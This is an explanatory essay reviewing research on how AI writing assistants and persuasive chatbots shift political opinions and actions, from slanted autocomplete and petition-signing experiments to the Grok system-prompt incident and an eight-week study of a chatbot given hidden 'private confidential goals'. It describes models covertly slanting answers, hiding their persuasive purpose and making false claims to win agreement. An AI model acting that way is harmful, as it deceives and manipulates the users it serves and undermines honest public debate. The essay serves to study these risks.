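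In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their views weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time GPT-4 made the suggestions, which leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Participants who saw them shifted from their earlier positions towards the assistant's, while the control group's views did not change. Most of those who saw the slanted suggestions again called them reasonable and balanced, and denied that the assistant had influenced their views.

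The researchers told some participants about the bias before the writing task and others straight after it, but neither message reduced the shift. They had expected a warning to help because similar measures have worked against misinformation.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, calls the effect "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. "Manipulation" is a fair description of the experiments, because the researchers chose a slant and hid it from the writers. The writers were shown one side of a question, and most thought it was balanced. It is unknown how long the effect lasts. It may fade within days, or it may build up in people who write with the same assistant every day.

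### How an assistant could change a writer's mind

Saving effort explains some of the shift in the texts. Paid participants want to finish, so they may accept a suggestion that is good enough without changing their minds. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the texts of people who finished in under 160 seconds moved furthest towards the assistant's position. But the texts of those who took four to six minutes still moved about half as far, and participants on average wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

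Saving effort also doesn't explain why the survey answers changed, especially among people who accepted no suggestions. Those people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may have differed from the rest. But they probably disagreed with the assistant more than most, which would tend to hide a shift towards its view.

People may also come to believe what they have written. According to self-perception theory, someone without a settled view infers what she thinks from her own behaviour. If she has just written three sentences in favour of testing, she concludes that she must be in favour of it. In the theory of cognitive dissonance, a writer feels discomfort when she notices that her essay went further than her opinion, and she relieves it by changing her opinion to match.

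The assistant may also affect which considerations come to mind. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied this by interviewing 19 people straight after a writing session, while replaying it on screen, and by reanalysing 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Interviewees described starting with their own ideas and losing track of them when a suggestion appeared. They began asking whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of what they thought about the question. Their standard for agreement was low. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked the assistant's cheerful view and argued against it, but still wrote about the points the assistant had raised.

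The logs fit these accounts. People with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, apparently because they spent the time reading suggestions. Those who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had roughly four times the odds of including it in their essay and 65 per cent higher odds of writing about it in their own words. These correlations may overstate the assistant's influence, because the model continues what a person has typed, so someone who brings up loneliness will get suggestions about it. But the assistants were assigned at random, and the two groups' essays still tended towards different topics.

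The controls show that saved effort cannot fully explain the shift. Nor can new information, because people who read the same arguments in a list shifted less. But the controls do not show whether participants shifted because they came to believe their own essays or because they saw a slanted set of arguments. Participants who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions may still have written one-sided essays in their own words and come to believe them. And reading a list once is different from seeing an argument appear whenever one pauses to think. The failure of the warnings fits the slanted set of arguments slightly better as an explanation, because knowing that a set is one-sided does not tell people what is missing.

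### Assistants that nobody told to lean

Most people write with assistants that have no instruction to take a side. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In the main study, 1,501 British adults gave their opinions on political propositions as a rating, bullet points and a paragraph. A model then wrote a paragraph from one of these, which participants could edit until it reflected their view. They edited it only 23 per cent of the time, and preferred it to their own writing in 63 per cent of cases.

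Readers who did not know that AI was involved then rated both versions. Writers came across as more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more extreme (by 4.5 points) and less angry in the AI versions. Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. Yet when the researchers warned a new group that AI tends to have this effect, people edited no more often and liked the AI paragraphs just as much. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not help either. Generating several drafts and picking the one likely to distort the stance least cut the exaggeration by 55 per cent, but writers then chose the AI version 49 per cent of the time instead of 59, so companies that sell writing help have little reason to use this method.

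The study did not measure whether the writers' own views changed, so its findings mainly concern the collective process. A councillor who received fifty such letters would think the town's residents were more certain and more divided than they are. She might also find the letters more convincing than ones written without AI. In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI paragraphs shifted opinions 1.4 points more than the human ones. This advantage came from the paragraphs that most changed how the writer came across.

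Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found an apparently opposite effect in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them a chatbot. The share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher among people who let the chatbot write much of the text than among people who wrote unaided. Participants chose how much to use it, so those with weak opinions may have relied on it more. The results may also differ because Röttger and colleagues gave their models the writer's position to argue for, whereas a chatbot that receives only the question may well weigh up both sides.

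A second test avoided the problem of self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students' changes went in many directions, while the models' changes all moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars, as the researchers read them, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and tended to replace personal experience with impersonal argument.

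### Do the models share a lean?

If each company's model leaned a different way, the slants might partly offset one another across a town. If they all lean the same way, a resident who switches assistants gets the same slant. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* to find out which is the case. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 ways of asking for a text, such as "write a blog about", from real chatbot conversations and combined them into 2.49 million prompts. They ran a subset on eight models that were current in November 2024, and used one of the eight to classify the stance of each answer.

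A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers to neutrally worded prompts took the same position. All eight models had one on at least 70 per cent of the issues. This figure includes neutral defaults, so it overstates how often the models took sides. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had a default on 180 issues, but it was neutral on 69 of them and for or against on 111. Hardly anyone would object to some of those 111 stances, such as opposition to domestic violence. However, the models' stances were very similar, and on a subset of 20 issues all eight were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters.

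Rousseau's worry about a town with fewer independent opinions than voters therefore applies, at least to the models of 2024. But the experiments probably overstate how far an ordinary assistant moves its users. The full sentences suggested in the 2023 experiment took the assigned side 86 per cent of the time, whereas IssueBench counts a model as having a default if it takes one side at least 50 per cent of the time. Autocomplete also tends to follow the writer. In Jakesch and colleagues' early trials, the model went along with people who argued firmly against its assigned side. The researchers had to repeat the hidden instruction just before the latest sentence to keep the model on that side, and an ordinary assistant has no such reminder.

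### From "delve" to "fair"

Language models also use certain words unusually often, and these now appear in a good deal of writing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that people used a language model on at least 13.5 per cent of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on British and Swedish parliamentary texts from before ChatGPT and on machine-written versions of them. When they applied it to recent texts, they found that undisclosed use of language models had risen steadily in both parliaments since 2022. But a politician can sign a text without adopting its vocabulary, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have adopted these words.

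Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such test in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, whose revised version covers podcasts up to April 2026. They had GPT models polish human texts and noted which words became more frequent. Then they transcribed 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation. They estimated how often people would have said each word without ChatGPT, using a mix of other words whose frequency had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 per cent above that estimate in the second year after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a margin unlikely to be due to chance.

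In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a weaker version of the same pattern in 22.1 million words from podcasts. As a group, words associated with AI became moderately more common, while their synonyms hardly changed in frequency. The rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" became rarer.

Podcasts cannot show how a word passes from a chatbot to a person, so Yakura and colleagues added an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

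These studies measured word use and provide very little evidence about values. A person can start saying "delve" without changing her mind about any political question. The researchers chose words that models overuse, and few of these are words people use to judge what is fair or selfish. Monti predicted that the range of value words in a community will narrow, but Yakura and colleagues found that the words ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, which counts somewhat against his prediction. Speakers also seem able to resist ChatGPT's influence, since the use of "delve" fell below the level expected without ChatGPT once the word had become known as a sign of AI writing. However, they have to recognise a word as a chatbot's to resist it this way, and few people would recognise "efficient".

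*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues, much as Monti does, that AI can narrow the resources people have for imagining and judging other social arrangements. It cites the autocomplete experiments in support. Those experiments show that participants' opinions shifted, but the participants were answering a question someone else had framed, and the experiments did not test whether they also changed the terms in which they judged it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change in values. Its 53 participants' moral judgements shifted after they talked to the chatbot and had shifted further two weeks later, but the chatbot had been instructed to change them.

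The best support for Monti's prediction comes from what people wrote. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about staying connected, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction and loneliness. When models revised the student essays, first-person experience tended to disappear. In both cases the text gave different reasons and so evaluated the issue in different terms. This is some way short of value capture, in which a framing comes to dominate a person's own reasoning. To find out whether the writers' own reasoning changed, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question a month later, without the assistant. A driver who once wrote that losing the number 12 would be unfair to his mother might still give that reason, or he might talk about passenger throughput instead.

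## Short conversations with chatbots told to persuade

A chatbot that argues a case gives users a chance to object, whereas an autocomplete assistant influences writers while they are focused on their own sentences. Conversations with such a chatbot therefore look more like the exchange of reasons that Habermas described. Since 2024, several teams have measured how much these conversations change people's views. They instruct a chatbot to persuade people of a political position, then compare those who talked to it with those who did not. The teams pay participants, so the results show what happens once a conversation has started but give little evidence of how many people would start one without payment.

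### How the researchers measured persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these projects, which involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues, from housing to national security. Each participant first rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about one issue. Those in the treatment group then talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they rated the statements again.

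The persuasive effect is the difference between the average final rating in this group and the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the first group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is 10 points. This is an average change in ratings, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone may have moved 10 points, or a few people may have moved much further. In the last of the three experiments, leading commercial models had effects of 8.6 to 11.8 points.

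A month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect remained. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by about 3 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Some of this advantage may come from conversations containing more text.

Other research found no such advantage. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, reports that neither customised messages nor conversations did better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues contrast their result with a smaller study by Argyle and others (2025), in which GPT-4 argued with Americans about immigration and schools. That study may have been too small to detect a difference of three points.

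### Training, instructions and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were more persuasive, as many people had feared, but the gain was modest. Persuasiveness rose by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for the first stage of training. Post-training could make a bigger difference.

The study tested two kinds of post-training for persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment produced no reliable gain. The second method used a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that two of Meta's open Llama models achieved without it. The smaller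 of the two rose from about 6 points to about 9, an increase close to the paper's headline figure of 51 per cent. It then persuaded at least as well as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive model. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

At each door, the property firm's canvasser on Station Road chose whatever was most likely to get a signature. The reward model automates that choice. A campaign with little money could use it, since many small open models can run on a laptop.

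Ordinary post-training can also make a model more persuasive, even if no one intends it. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. That is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The model's instructions also affected how far it moved opinions. Each conversation used one of eight prompts. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and most of the others named a technique from research on human persuasion. The information prompt, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. Two well-known techniques did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's moral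 values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing.

Personalization had the smallest effect. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also their age, gender, party and other details. They put this information in the prompt, the training data or the reward model. On average it added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and these results suggest that most people respond to the same argument in much the same way. However, even the non-personalized chatbots could read the objections participants typed, so those conversations also involved some tailoring.

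### What is information density?

The researchers attribute most of these differences to information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. This measure counts statements like "the number 12 bus runs ten minutes late every morning" but not opinions like "the town deserves better buses". GPT-4o found 466,769 such claims in more than 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers (1 would be a perfect correlation).

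Prompts that led the models to make more claims also made them more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. The reward model also led the Llama models to make more claims, although its training target was opinion change. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion across conditions, and 75 per cent among the commercial models.

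These figures don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers randomized the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change a model's tone or how directly it answers. The correlation between claims and persuasion is also uncertain because it is based on only eight prompts. The estimate is 0.77, but the data are compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.99. Still, participants who reported learning more also tended to be in the conditions that persuaded more, which is consistent with the claims having an effect. That explanation also fits earlier research in which new information moved people's political attitudes largely regardless of their party or starting view.

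### More claims, less accuracy

To check the claims, the researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search score each one from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers' scores. The study counts a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81 per cent did. This threshold is lenient because it includes claims that are only somewhat more right than wrong.

Accuracy fell where the models packed in more information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78 per cent of the time under other prompts and 62 per cent under the information prompt. For GPT-4.5 the share fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 in another. Four other comparisons by Hackenburg and colleagues show how persuasion and accuracy moved together or apart:

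| Change to the model | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks the replies (Llama) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Information prompt plus an order to fabricate (large Llama) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

Telling the model to fabricate lowered its accuracy without making it more persuasive, which suggests that false claims are a by-product of the effort to persuade rather than the reason it succeeds. Across all conditions, the number of false claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than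 truth." He suspects that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones.

If he is right, a developer could reduce the problem by having a chatbot stop when it runs out of evidence. But a campaign that cares only about results has no reason to want that. The 500 conversations that combined the most effective models, prompts and training moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent (about seven) were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16 per cent (about one) were inaccurate.

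### Candidates in three countries

Opinions about policy may be easier to shift than loyalty to a candidate. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which *Nature* published on the same day as the *Science* paper. Voters exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two main candidates in their country's election. The researchers told the chatbot which candidate each voter preferred and instructed it to stay polite and factual. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

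*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the results by country. More than 2,300 Americans took part two months before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of advertisements that other researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbot for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. A co-author of the study puts this shift at 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, apparently for the conversations about policy. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles tested before their 2025 elections, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Smithsonian magazine reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points in a further experiment in Massachusetts on a ballot measure to legalise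 psychedelic drugs.

Americans may have moved less because they already knew so much about Harris and Trump. Earlier experiments found that information about a candidate sways voters more when they know less about that candidate, and few voters are likely to have had firm views on psychedelics. If so, chatbots would influence voters more in local elections and referendums than in the contests people worry about most.

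About a third of the American effect remained after a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers. Chatbots that discussed policy were more persuasive than those that discussed personality, and they did more to win over opponents than to strengthen existing support. Facts again seemed to matter, since the chatbot's effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland when the researchers stopped it from using them.

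Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries, chatbots supporting the right-leaning candidate made more false claims than chatbots supporting the opponent. The researchers checked the claims with an AI fact-checker they had tested against professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. The researchers link this pattern to earlier findings that social media users on the right share more inaccurate information, which models may pick up in training. If both parties in a race used the same model with the same instructions, people who talked to the right-leaning candidate's chatbot would hear more false claims, even if neither party had asked for them.

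### Newer models and campaign advertisements

Comparisons between chatbots and advertising from earlier elections are rough because the people and the questions differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a more direct comparison. In August 2025, the researchers randomly assigned Americans to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or watch something unrelated. They measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's position, so their figures are percentage points, not points on an opinion scale.

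The question was whether immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On a second question, the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage and moved opinion 13.6 points toward their side. A technical fault replaced the video on that question with a blank page, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most. The chatbots may have been more persuasive partly because they had more time. That is still a real advantage, but a campaign can show a video to people who would never agree to a conversation.

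A second experiment in late 2025 tested Grok 4 again, along with three newer models. Each model argued against the participant's existing view. Averaged over both questions and both directions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7 per cent of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 11.8. These averages have wide margins of error because the effects varied a lot with the direction of the argument. But the order was nearly the same in the first experiment, in which an earlier Claude model also came first. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the more liberal position. The researchers can't say whether the models argue that side better or whether the conservatives in their sample were easier to move.

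Chen and colleagues also reused the information prompt from the *Science* study, word for word, and found no overall advantage. The prompt made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11. To find out why, they had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more sources and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged the user to do something, such as call a state representative, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt.

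This seems to contradict both earlier studies. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies. But the strategies that Chen and colleagues rated were not randomly assigned, so cause and effect may run the other way. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the user has started to agree, and more likely to keep rebutting someone who resists, which would also explain why rebuttals were associated with less persuasion. The prompt's failure is harder to dismiss, because the researchers assigned prompts at random. Telling a model to use more facts evidently doesn't work for every model. GPT-5 may already have offered enough facts without the instruction and lost something else when it followed it.

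### From opinions to signatures

Campaigns want votes, money and signatures, and a shift on an opinion scale may produce none of them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could get people to sign real British petitions, for causes including proportional representation, nuclear disarmament and better treatment of mother pigs. Across two experiments, 14,779 people talked to a model for about seven minutes. Most talked to a model instructed to win their signature without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group talked to a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by entering a name and email address on a separate site. At the end, the researchers told all participants the purpose of the study.

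In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. The second, in March 2026, used newer models and different instructions, and the conversation raised the share by 19.7 points. People also gave the organisation behind the petition more money, but only about eight pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. The effects on signing matched or exceeded those of many earlier experiments with human canvassers and direct messages, but those experiments differ widely from one another.

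The control group never discussed the cause, so the results combine the effect of the chatbot's persuasion with the effect of spending seven minutes on a subject and hearing a request. A model that only described the petition and asked for a signature might have produced a good part of the increase.

The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Support for the petition grew more in combinations where participants said they had learned more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between reported learning and signing was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero. The second experiment produced almost the same two correlations.

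That experiment also compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would sign raised signatures by 21.2 points, and leading people through a series of small commitments raised signatures by 20.6. A combined strategy, which let the model choose from all the others, raised signatures the most, by 23.7 points.

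Fifteen conditions, or eight, is a small sample for claiming that two things are unrelated. The strategies' effects on signing also differed by at most 7.5 points, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with. Even the weakest strategy had two-thirds the effect of the strongest. It is therefore safer to say that facts had no special advantage in getting people to sign than that they didn't help.

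Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting existing supporters to act mobilization. Human campaigns do both, often with different volunteers and scripts.

### One laptop, two residents

Suppose a couple on Station Road open a chatbot that the campaign for the bus lane has put on its website. He drives to work and opposes the lane. She takes the number 12 bus and has supported the lane from the start, but has never got round to signing the petition.

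He types that the lane will double the queue of cars. The chatbot answers with seven figures, including passengers per hour, the share of cars with only one person in them and the results of bus lanes in three other towns. He used to live in one of those towns and says the figure for it is wrong. The chatbot thanks him, withdraws it and supplies four more. Three of the eleven figures are false, including the one he caught. By the end of the conversation, he has moved from 20 to 35 on a 100-point scale, but he still won't sign.

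A woman tells the chatbot that she already supports the bus lane. It gives her no figures but asks how losing ten minutes each morning affects her, tells her she sounds like someone who acts on her beliefs, and asks when she plans to sign the petition. When she types that she'll sign tonight, it asks whether before or after dinner. She signs before dinner, and her opinion of the bus lane hasn't changed.

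His half of the conversation looks like discourse. The chatbot made claims to truth, he disputed one, and it conceded. Vargiu and Nai find such results somewhat hopeful, because the chatbot persuaded people most when it was polite and offered evidence, which political debate often lacks. If all the figures had been true and relevant, it would be hard to object to his thinking better of the lane now, since Habermas expected good arguments to change people's minds.

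But he could check only the figure he happened to know. In the most persuasive conditions of the *Science* study, a model made 22.5 claims per conversation, and nobody can look up that many in nine minutes. The listener has to take most of them on trust, and their number may itself seem like evidence to him. The correlation of 0.87 was with how much people felt they had learned, and people can also feel they have learned something from a false claim. His one successful objection didn't change the chatbot's conclusion, because the chatbot replaced the figure he objected to with another.

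He also didn't hear from the other side. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the two December papers, Argyle cites Habermas's ideal of the "unforced force of the better argument" and adds that it works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Eleven true figures could still have misled him if they left out the cost of the lane or the effect on side streets. At a public hearing, the motorists' association would have raised both.

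Her conversation contained almost no reasons, but it may be the less troubling of the two. She had already formed her will, and the chatbot helped her act on it. Party volunteers do the same when they call known supporters on election day and ask what time they plan to vote. The volunteers are acting strategically, in Habermas's sense, but they deceive nobody. The case would be different if the chatbot had hidden its purpose, as the models in the petition experiments did, or if it had got her husband to sign while he still opposed the lane.

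The harder problem with her signature is how it affects the collective process. Councillors read a petition as a sign of how many residents care enough to act. When volunteers collect the signatures, the number also reflects how many people would give up their evenings for the cause. A campaign with a chatbot can collect signatures without volunteers giving up that time. If only one side of the argument about Station Road has a chatbot, the councillors may see 400 signatures against 150 in a town where equal numbers of people hold each view.

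## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in an everyday chatbot

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up violence against white farmers in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed the farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply about whether white South Africans face a genocide. The South African government strongly denies that there is one. Musk, who is from South Africa, has repeatedly claimed that some of its politicians promote such a genocide, as Newsday (2025) reports.

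Late the next day, xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. California time. The employee had instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, in violation of company policy. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and stop employees from changing them without review. According to SpaceDaily, it also promised to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. In February, the company had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

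Users noticed the May change within hours because it was clumsy. Golbeck suspected that whoever made it had meant the response to come up less often. A more careful instruction might have slanted Grok's answers only when someone asked about South Africa or refugees, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the slant was deliberate. The incident also supports part of Monti's charge of domination, because one employee could change overnight what a chatbot said about politics to all its users, who had no say in it.

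Publishing the system prompt helps only if the published version is complete and the company has no other means of control. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI may also steer Grok through further training or by adjusting the probabilities of its output. In June 2025 Musk asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train Grok on, and PolitiFact found many falsehoods among the replies. After Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, xAI blamed a line in the system prompt that the programmer Simon Willison could not find in the published versions. Willison also found that Grok looked up Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions, according to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025). Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers who tested Grok on election questions in October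 2026 found that some requests contained extra instructions that users could not see.

### A chatbot with a private goal

Most people don't use chatbots to argue about politics, so experiments that pay them to do so can't show how far a company could shift its users' opinions if it were more careful than xAI's employee. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) come closer in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot, got people used to it and then gave it a hidden political goal.

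The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot had web search, a voice mode and a phone app, much like commercial chatbots. People who already used another chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks the researchers paid participants to do small tasks with the study's chatbot, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

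The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks, from 5 August to 28 September 2026. A control group of 1,106 kept using the ordinary chatbot. A stealth group of 1,422 used one with the hidden goal. The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but as part of the final survey they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. This last group let the researchers repeat a standard persuasion experiment with the same kind of people and the same issue.

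The issue was universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions. Few Americans have firm views on it, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so the researchers expected opinions to change easily. UBI can also come up naturally in everyday conversations about work and money. An AI company might want to promote it, too. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied such payments as a response to jobs lost to AI.

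In the stealth group, the system prompt contained an extra section headed "Private confidential goals". It described the model as an opponent of UBI if the user supported it, a proponent if the user opposed it, and one or the other at random if the user was neutral. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, the model was told to mention UBI as one idea in that area and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave UBI out if no opening came up. A second model checked each insertion and cut closing paragraphs where the mention looked forced.

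Suppose a user asks for help with a household budget after a cut in working hours. The chatbot drafts the budget, then adds two sentences saying that some people propose a regular payment to everyone for situations like this, but that it would cost a great deal and might go to many who don't need it. In Habermas's terms this is covert strategic action, because the budget is genuine help and the user takes the one-sided argument as part of it.

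### One point against twenty-one

The final survey asked three questions about UBI, each answered on a five-point scale. The table gives the average shift towards the side the chatbot argued for. The brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals, the ranges of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The yes-or-no measure counts supporters of a $1,500 monthly payment as yes votes and everyone else, including neutral respondents, as no votes.

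| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| All three questions, in standard deviations | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes-or-no vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The effect of hidden persuasion is at the edge of what the experiment could detect. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a shift in the intended direction. On the yes-or-no measure, it is indistinguishable from zero. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect in any week and no clear sign of one building up.

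The tenfold difference between the two averages is partly due to timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation straight after it ended, whereas someone in the stealth group might have read a remark about UBI in August and answered the survey at the end of September. They had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the stealth effect was small. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, the remaining shift would be about 0.14 standard deviations, roughly four times the stealth effect.

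### Exposure and acceptance

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most persuasion experiments ensure that people receive the message and measure only whether they accept it, but Velez and colleagues could measure both.

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to come across UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and suggested questions about money to the home screen, in all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI in conversation with 60 per cent of the stealth group. The researchers estimate that reaching that many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

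The chatbot mentioned UBI in only about 3.4 per cent of the group's conversations. People rarely raised economic problems (1.8 per cent of conversations) or everyday questions about money and work (4.5 per cent). When a user did write something that could have led to UBI, the chatbot brought it up only about 11 per cent of the time. It would have had even fewer opportunities to bring up other political subjects, such as immigration (0.3 per cent of conversations) or abortion (0.04 per cent).

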